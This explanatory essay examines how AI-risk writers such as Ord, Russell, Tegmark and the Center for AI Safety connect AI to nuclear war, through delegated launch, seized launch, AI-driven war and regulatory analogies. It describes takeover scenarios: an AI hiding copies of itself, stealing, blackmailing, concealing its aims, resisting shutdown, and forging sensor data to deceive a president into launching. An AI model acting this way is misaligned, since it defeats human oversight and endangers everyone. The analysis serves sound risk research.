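# Nuclear weapons in the arguments of AI existential-risk writers

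## What does it mean to call nuclear weapons a route to AI catastrophe?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some signatories know the nuclear subject well, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies what a nuclear war would do to harvests, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. But the statement lists nuclear war as a separate risk and does not mention AI causing one.

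People who write about AI as a threat to human survival often mention nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. Some describe how AI could set off a nuclear war. Others use nuclear weapons as a measure of how bad AI could be, or as an example of governments getting a dangerous technology under some control. These uses are easy to confuse, and an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

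### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its potential, including a collapse from which it never recovers. In *The precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), who did much to shape the idea, sorted such catastrophes into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form.

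Extinction is a very high bar. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the book of the same name, Ord gave the example of the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. Civilisation did not collapse. Climate scientists in CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) expect the famine that might follow a full-scale war between the United States and Russia to kill more than 5 billion people. The world has a little over 8 billion, so around 3 billion would remain, about as many as were alive in 1960. It would be the worst thing that has ever happened, but humanity would still exist. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a disaster would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in all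 the different environments where people live, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Researchers often use a looser term, global catastrophe, for disasters below that threshold. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study the military uses of AI, define it as at least one million deaths within a few years, across several regions. The estimated famine would kill five thousand times that many people, but that doesn't settle whether it would be existential.

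Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive it, because of how many possible futures it would rule out. Extinction would leave only one future, in which nobody makes any more choices. A permanent collapse would leave a few limited futures, so nearly everything of value that might have happened would be lost in that case too. If the survivors of a war needed a thousand years to rebuild, their collapse would not qualify, however dreadful those years were, because it would not be permanent. The survivors could not tell at the time which kind of collapse they were living through.

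The other two terms concern the AI. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI can be misaligned without being superintelligent, as a mediocre trading program that fakes its profits would be. A superintelligence that did exactly what its makers hoped would not be misaligned.

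In the best-known argument for extinction by AI, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins present it, a system with superhuman planning ability gets around human oversight because oversight is in its way, then alters the Earth on a large scale for its own purposes. People die because nothing in its goals favours keeping them alive. Many leading researchers think this highly unlikely. Still, in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the review cites, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. This scenario involves no nuclear weapons and does not obviously need them.

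### Warheads, warnings and minutes

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Some 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620 (SIPRI 2026).

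States justify these arsenals by deterrence. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, describes how each side in the Cold War tried to hold enough weapons that the other would never strike first, for fear of catastrophic retaliation. The threat works only if retaliation would still come after an attack has begun, which is why nuclear planning is so hurried. It also works only on people who have something to lose and are choosing whether to fire, so it does not protect against a launch that nobody in authority chose.

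Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or prevents a nuclear launch. The American arrangements are the best documented. They are made up of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

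A warning starts with infrared satellites, which watch for missile launches around the world, and ground radars, which track incoming objects. Officers then assess whether the attack is real. They want evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, because a fault that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause one in the other.

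If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the top commanders, who describe the attack and the options. The president alone decides. As the Congressional Research Service explains, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, though officers may question an order they think illegal. The president can pick from a book of prepared war plans or, if there is time, ask for a different one. To give the order, the president reads out personal codes from a card, which prove only the president's identity to the Pentagon. The order then goes to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Bruce Blair, an expert on these procedures whom the Congressional Research Service (2020) quotes, estimated that the war room would carry it out "in a minute or so" and that land-based missiles could leave their silos in two minutes.

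A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Everything from detection to launch has to fit into that time if the president wants to fire before the warheads land. Some analysts estimate that the other steps would leave the president less than 10 minutes to take in the facts and decide.

The president does not have to decide within 10 minutes, however. American submarines at sea might well survive an attack, and bombers can leave their bases early, so the United States could retaliate later. Some analysts would give up prompt launch altogether, because the United States had several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and a president who launched in response to one would have started a nuclear war. Defenders of prompt launch answer that a president is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for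 an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The dispute matters for AI because the case for using faster machines in this process is much weaker if the president can take longer to decide.

Most of the deaths in the famine estimate come after the explosions, from nuclear winter, which is the global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities. Its severity depends on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that a firestorm drives into the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and helps keep the soot aloft, while the ground below gets darker and colder. Harvests fail, including in countries that had no part in the war.

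Scientists agree fairly well about what a lot of soot at that height would do, but not about how much would get there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that university and civilian government scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross sides with the civilians on motive but concedes that the uncertainties are real. The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided choosing between the rival studies. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

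### Three routes from AI to nuclear war

In the delegated launch route, humans hand nuclear decisions to an AI system, which then errs or escalates. Suppose a government fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it gives an AI system standing authority to retaliate. The system then mistakes a cluster of research rockets for incoming missiles and launches a nuclear strike.

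In a seized launch, a misaligned AI breaks into nuclear systems or deceives people into firing the weapons. Suppose the AI gets into a military network and plants the same false attack in both the radar and the satellite data. The president sees the attack in two seemingly independent sources, has only a few minutes to decide, and gives a genuine order to launch.

In the route called AI-driven war, AI makes nuclear war between states more likely, but humans still decide whether to use the weapons. For example, two rival states might each believe the other is a year away from an unbeatable lead in military AI, and one might bomb the other's data centres. If the fighting spreads, the losing side's leader might order a nuclear strike.

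The routes affect the launch procedure at different points. Delegation replaces the leader's decision with a machine's. An intruder forges the warning or the order, or bypasses both. In an AI-driven war, every part of the procedure may work as designed, and the danger comes from whatever led the leader to the decision.

Of the three routes, only seized launch requires a misaligned AI. A system with delegated authority could have exactly the goal its makers wanted, to retaliate if and only if an attack is under way, and still misjudge whether one is. An AI-driven war depends even less on what the AI does, because the rivalry and fear behind it are human. None of the routes requires superintelligence by definition, though an AI would have to be very capable to break into a launch system.

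This separation has some support in the literature. Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI "in-, around-, or against- nuclear weapons" could make escalation more likely, and deliberately leave aside the dangers of future general AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also list military escalation separately from loss of control. Someone who thinks misalignment is unrealistic can consistently worry about delegating launch decisions to AI and about AI-driven war. Likewise, evidence that AI is making war more likely is not evidence that AI systems will act against their developers.

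Official policy is against delegating the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision, and Congress has since made the need for "positive human actions" part of its own stated policy. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether either country has acted on the agreement.

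AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, goes further, arguing that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision to AI at all. Its reasons are that there are no data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, that an enemy could feed it false inputs, and that political leaders do not hand the biggest decision of their lives to anyone. The last reason is the strongest, and it applies to dictators at least as well as to presidents. It is less convincing when leaders expect to be killed before they can make the decision.

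It also leaves open how much a leader relies on machines before deciding. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" with a human still in the loop. If an AI system misjudges a warning and a president launches nuclear weapons because of it, a human has made the decision, and the case belongs under AI-driven war.

A flash war is a war that automated systems escalate faster than humans can intervene. It counts as AI-driven war if the systems escalate a conventional war and leave a president to decide in a panic whether to use nuclear weapons, and as delegated launch if the systems also control the warheads.

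In a scenario close to seized launch, a person uses AI to attack nuclear systems. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that an AI-enabled cyberattack "might trigger the release of nuclear weapons". The break-in could look much the same, but the AI need not be misaligned, because it may be doing just what its user asked. American law already requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command and control would withstand a cyberattack. Congress had hostile states in mind, but a defence that keeps them out would also be of some use against a misaligned AI.

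To argue that nuclear weapons are a route to existential catastrophe from AI, a writer has to show both that AI could lead to a nuclear war and that humanity would not survive the war or would not recover from it. Ord guesses that humanity would survive.

### Two comparisons that are not routes

If the nuclear states dismantled every warhead, all three routes to AI catastrophe would close. The May 2023 statement's claim about AI would still stand, because it mentions nuclear war only as a comparison.

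One such comparison uses nuclear war to convey how serious the risk from AI is. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carries the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is somewhat stronger than the statement people signed. They agreed that both dangers should be global priorities, while the headline presents the dangers themselves as comparable. The signed statement also uses the word "extinction" only for AI and lists nuclear war among "societal-scale risks". The comparison is useful because people already fear nuclear war, and it would work equally well if AI never had any connection to nuclear weapons.

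Writers also cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for regulating AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued in the same press release that the world "has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and should put the same effort into AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments could license the most advanced AI systems much as they regulate nuclear technology, and that an international body could check compliance as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes.

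This argument has some merit. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the world's stock has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. But the precedent looks weaker than it did in 2023. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the long decline in warhead numbers to reverse. On 19 November 2026, however, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

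The model is also hard to apply to AI because arms control depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has. Governments can count warheads and missiles. As the AI Frontiers commentary points out, a government can estimate the size of a rival's data centres, but it has no comparable way to find out what the AI inside them could do in a war.

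## What do Ord, Russell and Tegmark say about nuclear weapons in their books?

Ord, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark have each written a widely read book on what advanced AI could do to humanity. In Ord's account of an AI takeover, nuclear weapons are at most one of several options the AI might use. Russell mainly uses nuclear technology as a comparison. Tegmark writes about nuclear war at length, but mostly as a disaster humans might cause without AI.

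### Ord: how an AI might take control

*The Precipice* covers existential risks of every kind, from asteroids to engineered diseases, and Ord ranks misaligned AI as the largest. He argues that a system that maximises some reward will get less of it if people switch the system off or change the reward. The system therefore has a reason to prevent both, and to hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it.

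In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an authorised excerpt from the book, Ord describes one way such a system might seize control. It gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, making it practically impossible to delete. It takes over millions more machines for their computing power and steals from the bank accounts it can reach through them. It then uses this money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to recruit people. This makes it about as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld and much harder to get rid of. Ord points out that human criminals have already done all of these things.

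Ord suggests several ways the AI could get from there to control of the world. It could take over most of the world's computers, make itself far more intelligent, invent new weapons, or manipulate the leaders of major powers. In the last option he gives, people under the AI's control "use weapons of mass destruction to cripple the rest of humanity".

The phrase covers both nuclear and biological weapons, though Ord does not name nuclear weapons here. He considers engineered pandemics a much bigger existential risk than nuclear war. If the weapons were nuclear, this would be a seized launch in which people fire them. Ord neither says that the AI starts a nuclear war nor rules it out.

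The word "cripple" also matters, because the AI in this story does not have to kill everyone. Survivors of an ordinary nuclear war could try to rebuild, but if the war had brought an AI to power, they would have to do so against the wishes of something far more capable than they are. A war that billions of people survived could therefore still be an existential catastrophe, because the AI would make the loss permanent.

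### What Ord's numbers do and don't show

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all risks together. In *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, an account of a seminar Ord gave, Lacey describes the 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, but in Ord's book it is the chance of any existential catastrophe.

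Ord's AI catastrophes may involve nuclear weapons even though his AI figure is a hundred times his nuclear one. The nuclear figure combines the chance that a nuclear war happens this century with the chance that such a war would be existential. A 5% chance of war and a 2% chance that the war is existential would give 1 in 1,000, as would chances of 0.2% and 50%. The figure is low partly because the war may never happen, and that has little bearing on what an AI could do if it set out to start one.

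A nuclear war started by AI would fit most naturally under Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, because the AI's goals would cause the disaster and the warheads would only be its means. If the AI got people to fire nuclear weapons in one takeover out of five, those weapons would play a part in 2 of the 10 percentage points Ord gives to unaligned AI. That is twenty times his whole estimate for nuclear war, and neither estimate would have to change.

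Delegated launch and AI-driven war fit better under nuclear war, since neither requires a misaligned AI. If Ord took them into account, his estimate of about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war covers both of them and every other cause, which means he considered the risk from these two routes low.

Critics object that little evidence supports the largest of these estimates. Ord relies partly on a 2016 survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But AI researchers have a poor record as forecasters. They expected far too much in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s. People have also been predicting the end of the world for a very long time.

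Ord's central claim is that humanity cannot survive many centuries at this level of risk, so the exact number matters. At 1 in 6 per century, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 16%. If the AI figure were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the total risk would fall to roughly 1 in 13, and the chance of lasting that long would rise to about 45%.

Ord anticipated part of this objection. He concedes that the case for AI risk is "clearly speculative", but argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as asteroids. In the same 2016 survey, half the researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5% or more. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the problem, but it does not show that 1 in 10 is closer to the truth than 1 in 100.

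However, progress in AI has since weakened the complaint about over-optimistic forecasters. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord recalled that the leading AI systems were still playing Go and Atari games when he wrote the book, and that systems that use human language had become prominent in the five years since. He now considers the risk "certainly less speculative", though he accepts that AI may be easier to align than he feared.

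In that episode, Ord also said he thinks AI is better compared with nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations, because both have civilian uses that can be dangerous in their own right. He mentioned AI-driven weapons as one direct threat to humanity. He also pointed out that people feared nuclear weapons might end humanity from 1945 onwards, although scientists did not identify nuclear winter as a way it could happen until about 1983. Their fear was reasonable before anyone knew of a mechanism, which gives some support to people who worry about AI without knowing exactly how it would kill anyone. The support is weak, because no one ever found a mechanism for many other fears.

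Ord suggests that the United States seek an agreement with China so that nobody builds superintelligence until they have settled how to do it. He takes the idea from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals and to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, even though they were fierce adversaries.

### Russell: nuclear physics as a warning

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks the field has been building the wrong kind of machine, one that pursues a fixed objective set by engineers. Since nobody can write down everything people care about, a capable enough machine will sacrifice whatever its makers left out of that objective.

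Early in *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses nuclear physics to answer colleagues who say superhuman AI will never arrive. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* the next morning. He went for a walk and came up with the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. A patent for a nuclear weapon followed in 1939. Russell concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when the future of humanity is at stake.

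This is purely a comparison. The bomb shows how much was at stake in 1933, and no AI comes near one.

The example is also rather selective, because experts can be far too hopeful as well as far too dismissive. A few pages earlier Russell describes the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that founded AI research. Its organisers hoped for a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer, and researchers were still working on all of these problems when the book came out. But Russell only needs a sudden breakthrough to be possible, because that is enough to justify preparing for one.

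In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell instead uses nuclear power to argue that people who ignore a technology's dangers can lose its benefits too. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged the industry. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

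Russell also argues there, much as Ord does, that a superintelligent machine would not let people switch it off, and this argument does not depend on weapons of any kind.

The book also has a chapter on the misuse of AI. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, it covers surveillance, drones, deepfakes, biased algorithms and lost jobs. The review also discusses a scenario in which someone forges a video of the president ordering a nuclear strike and commanders believe it. The scenario comes from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rather than from Russell. The reviewer doubts it because a forged memo could do the same job and nobody seems to worry about forged memos. The American launch procedure gives another reason for doubt, since a forged video would not supply the president's codes.

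Russell compares AI weapons directly with nuclear ones. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he described autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, as potential weapons of mass destruction. Because no one has to direct each attack, a few people could use them to kill a billion, provided the weapons could find their victims. Unlike nuclear weapons, they leave no fallout, and an attacker can choose the victims and then safely occupy the territory. They are also cheaper and spread more easily. Russell thinks these advantages would make them very tempting to use.

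He preferred to treat this danger separately from the danger of losing control of AI, because such weapons would not be clever enough to take over the world. But he thought the two could be connected if an AI without a body took over a fleet of autonomous weapons to act in the physical world. This would be similar to an AI seizing control of a nuclear launch, but with drones instead of warheads. An AI that needed power stations and data centres would presumably prefer drones to nuclear weapons, for much the same reasons as a human conqueror would.

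Russell's main argument is that AI is both an opportunity and a threat, and that a fairly simple change of approach would keep most of the benefits and reduce the risks. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has been saying this since the 1990s.

### Tegmark: accidents, self-destruction and a motive for the AI

Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with both nuclear weapons and AI. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) uses nuclear weapons in several different ways. It begins with a story about a secret team that builds a superintelligence, and Tegmark compares the team's motives with those of the Manhattan Project physicists, who feared that someone less idealistic would build the bomb first. The chapter on near-term dangers comes closer to describing nuclear weapons as a route by which AI could lead to catastrophe.

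In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships cornered a Soviet submarine, the B-59, and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days and did not know whether a war had started. It was over 45°C on board, and men were fainting. The captain decided to fire a nuclear torpedo. He did not need Moscow's permission, but three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Tegmark asks what would have happened if the B-59 had been an autonomous submarine, with the decision to launch delegated to an AI.

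Tegmark asks a similar question about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The satellite seemed to be working, so protocol required Petrov to report an attack. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a war with only five missiles and told his commanders it was a false alarm. The satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. Tegmark asks what would have happened if an AI had been in Petrov's place and followed protocol. Petrov's job was to pass on a warning, though, and his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so this case belongs under AI-driven war.

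These stories do not prove that humans are safer than machines. The captain of the B-59 was human too, and an AI would not have suffered from the heat. A designer could also train an AI to treat a five-missile attack as suspicious.

Tegmark's own account of the USS Vincennes shows that having a human in charge doesn't always prevent a mistaken attack. In 1988 the ship's automated system gave its crew misleading information about an approaching Iranian airliner, and the captain, short of time, approved an attack that killed all 290 people on board. A president assessing a missile warning could make the same mistake.

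In 2023 the Future of Life Institute released *Artificial Escalation*, a short fictional film about the danger of machine speed. In the film, militaries have built AI into nuclear command and control, and a crisis turns into a "flash war" that moves too fast for the commanders to understand or stop. Because the film is fiction, it can make the danger vivid but cannot show how likely it is.

Tegmark also describes a range of long-term futures, including one in which humanity destroys itself before building superintelligence. Nuclear war is his main example of how this could happen. He thinks it highly unlikely that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war is as low as 1 in 1,000. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one within 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.995%. The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Weapons FAQs* makes a similar argument with a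 1% annual risk of global nuclear war, which gives a 63% chance within a century.

Tegmark's lower figure comes to about 9.5% over a century. If Ord's estimate is also right, at most about one such war in 95 would be existential. The two authors hold similar views on this. Tegmark cites calculations in which much of the world's best farmland cools by about 20°C for two summers, though he admits great uncertainty about the smoke. He thinks a global nuclear war might kill 90% of humanity but is unlikely, though not impossible, to cause extinction.

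The odds would be worse if a state built a doomsday device, a machine that responds to any attack by killing everyone on Earth. Szilard, the physicist in Russell's story, argued in 1950 that hydrogen bombs surrounded by cobalt could spread enough radioactivity to kill everyone. The device would be cheaper than an ordinary deterrent because the bombs could explode in place, without missiles. It would also be the purest form of delegated launch, although its trigger could be far simpler than an AI.

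Tegmark adds a case that does involve AI. Two superpowers each build billions of tiny drones that kill anyone not wearing that country's electronic tag, and when war breaks out by accident, nobody on Earth is wearing both tags. A nuclear doomsday device would make extinction even more likely. But humans build and release all these weapons, and the AI in the drones is "relatively dumb".

Human arsenals have another role in the scenario Tegmark calls "Conquerors", in which AI kills everyone. He suggests that an AI with nothing against people as such might still kill them because it felt threatened by their "thousands of hydrogen bombs on hair-trigger alert" and by the accidents that could set them off. He does not present nuclear weapons as the AI's method, which he thinks people would probably not understand until it was too late. In another scenario, a large thermonuclear explosion destroys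 the AI after it has helped its owners return humanity to medieval farming.

An AI that could exterminate humanity by some unimaginable method could presumably also disable a few thousand missiles, which sounds easier. Fear of nuclear weapons would lead it to kill everyone only if it expected people to build more, or to fire the ones they had before it could stop them.

The scenario does not depend on this motive either. The AI might kill people because they would resist a takeover, or because it wanted the atoms in their bodies to make paper clips. Getting rid of every warhead would remove only one of Tegmark's reasons for an AI to attack.

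## How does the Center for AI Safety get from military AI to nuclear war?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is the Center's fullest account of how AI could lead to disaster. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, competition between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and AIs that escape human control. Nuclear war comes up mainly under competition, in a section on the military AI arms race. Unlike Ord's takeover story, this path to war doesn't require an AI with hostile goals, because a military system that otherwise does what its owners built it to do could cause the war by making a mistake.

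The Center for AI Safety argues that AI can sort through battlefield data faster than officers can, so a military that uses it can act sooner, and its rivals have to keep up. Eventually people can no longer follow the fighting well enough to make good decisions, and commanders let machines decide instead, including about when to retaliate. If two rivals both retaliate automatically, a false alarm on one side can set off a real attack, which the other side's machines answer, starting a "flash war." Hendrycks and colleagues add that this would be especially dangerous if governments were also tempted by AI's speed to automate nuclear launches.

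The Center's evidence for the early steps is fairly good. In 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and autonomous drones probably attacked retreating forces in Libya. But these cases concern individual attacks, where a delay of seconds can decide who survives. Governments have much more reason to keep control of nuclear weapons and much less need to use them quickly.

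The evidence that states will automate retaliation is weaker. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. It might later have retaliated automatically too, but that was only a suggestion, and it concerned cyberattacks rather than nuclear attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how AI could make war more likely even if humans still decide whether to fight. Leaders might start wars more readily if they could send machines to fight instead of soldiers. A country might retaliate against the wrong enemy after a cyberattack whose source AI had helped disguise. Rapid changes in military technology might lead a government to think it could win a war it would actually lose. If any of these wars became nuclear, AI would have helped cause it.

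### Petrov, Arkhipov and the Flash Crash

Hendrycks and colleagues use the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov received in 1983 to show the danger of automated retaliation. They think that the Soviet Union would probably have launched a counterstrike if Petrov had passed the warning on, and that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war.

The incident is strong evidence that warning systems can produce convincing false alarms, but weaker evidence about automated retaliation, since Petrov did not control any missiles. In an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), technicians told Petrov that they could not find the reported missiles on radar or through telescopes. An automated system would have launched if it relied on the satellite alone, but not if it required two kinds of sensor to agree, as American officers do.

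The paper cites Arkhipov in its introduction, as an example of humanity surviving by luck, and again in its discussion of arms races. In the paper's version, firing the torpedo normally required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both gave it. Arkhipov could stop them only because he commanded the flotilla and happened to be on that submarine. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

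This supports the claim that rivalry can bring states close to a war neither wants. It is not an argument against machines, though, because a lock that required a code from Moscow would have stopped the two officers without any need for luck.

The 2010 Flash Crash is a better comparison for the last step. Trading programs reacted to one another and turned ordinary market movements into a collapse that wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The crash shows that automated systems can produce a result nobody wanted before people have time to react. The comparison is imperfect because the market soon recovered, while deaths in a flash war would be permanent.

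The comparison with the Flash Crash works best for cyberattacks, which can also happen in fractions of a second. A nuclear war is slower than automated trading, since a long-range missile may take half an hour to arrive. It can move too fast for people to make the decisions only if governments have already let machines launch the missiles. The Flash Crash shows why that would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect governments to do it.

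### Would a rational leader risk extinction?

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why leaders might knowingly take such risks. Suppose that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman military AIs, or that automating bioweapons research brings a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen. Suppose also that a country that refuses to do these things has a 99% chance of losing a war. They suggest that a rational leader may prefer the 10% chance of human extinction.

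Whether that is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Let D be the badness of defeat and E the badness of extinction, and assume that going ahead removes all risk of defeat. Refusing has an expected harm of 0.99 × D and going ahead has an expected harm of 0.10 × E, so going ahead is better only if E is less than 9.9 × D. A leader who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as losing the war should refuse.

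Most people would say extinction is far more than ten times as bad as losing a war. Japan lost the Second World War and was rich within a few decades, while nobody recovers from extinction. A dictator who expects the victors to execute him may see less of a difference, because he dies either way.

Going ahead may not remove the risk of defeat, either. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue that nobody gains much of an advantage when every side improves its weapons. If going ahead still leaves a chance *q* of defeat, provided humanity survives, then it is rational only if E is less than (9.9 − 9*q*) × D. With a 50% chance of defeat, extinction would have to be less than 5.4 times as bad as losing; with a 90% chance, less than 1.8 times as bad.

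The example is therefore a reasonable warning about leaders who care mostly about themselves or their regimes. It fits the paper's broader point that a choice can be rational for one party and disastrous for everyone. It does not show that a leader who cared about humanity would gamble this way, and neither version involves nuclear weapons.

### Where nuclear weapons are missing

The paper's short story "Automated Warfare" does not mention nuclear weapons either. A new technology makes surprise attacks faster and stealthier, so officials reluctantly let AI systems retaliate without waiting for a human decision. One system malfunctions and instantly launches an unprovoked attack, the other side's systems retaliate, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. The consequences are "devastating" for both sides, but the attacks could be nuclear, conventional or digital.

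The paper's list of ways rogue AIs could gain power also leaves out nuclear weapons. These AIs steal money, copy themselves to poorly monitored data centres and hire people as guards. They also use bioweapons to threaten humanity with mutually assured destruction, a phrase from the Cold War.

The paper also mentions nuclear weapons in examples of people misusing AI. In 2023 someone instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it looked up information about nuclear weapons but made no progress toward that goal. In another of the paper's stories, terrorists use an AI to steal nuclear secrets.

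In the paper, the main route from military AI to nuclear war is delegating launch decisions to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want nuclear states to keep making clear, at home and abroad, that a human must always decide whether to launch. They say little about what happens after a launch. They mention Cold War fears that nuclear weapons might cause extinction, but do not argue that a nuclear war today would do so, or that the survivors could never recover.

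Hendrycks later used nuclear deterrence as a model for controlling AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose deterring states from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. If a state tried, its rivals would disable the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. Carrying out this threat against a nuclear power could itself start an AI-driven war.

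### When a state can no longer retaliate

A state with a secure nuclear arsenal should rarely face the 99% chance of defeat in the Center's example, because it can threaten to destroy an invader. That would change if AI made the arsenal vulnerable. Submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding, and an AI that combined enough sensor data might find them. An attacker could then hope to destroy most of the other side's weapons in one strike and shoot down the rest.

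Owen Cotton-Barratt discusses this danger in the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024). If AI automated research, military technology could advance so quickly that the conditions behind today's peace would disappear. One state might lose its ability to strike back. Another might see that a rival was about to become unbeatable and, with no reason to trust the rival's promises, attack while it still could.

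AI already drives the war in this scenario, but the scenario could also lead a government to delegate launch decisions to machines. Fear of a disarming strike would give it a new reason to let machines retaliate, and a more convincing one than the general speed of modern warfare. Still, an attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at almost the same moment, since even one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

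Fear might be enough to start a nuclear war, even if the technology did not work. The World Economic Forum article that tells Petrov's story also quotes a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, who warned that AI might give people "itchier trigger fingers" by making them think they would lose if they hesitated. Maas and colleagues see much more potential for global catastrophe in the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons than in autonomous weapons alone, partly because it would be expensive to build enough autonomous weapons to cause one.

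### Would leaders give up the decision?

In a June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, denies that leaders will let machines launch nuclear weapons. He does not mention the Center for AI Safety's paper, but its argument that military AI could lead to nuclear war depends on leaders doing so. The Center launched AI Frontiers, as its *AI Safety Newsletter 51* announced, and the outlet still lists the Center as its supporter.

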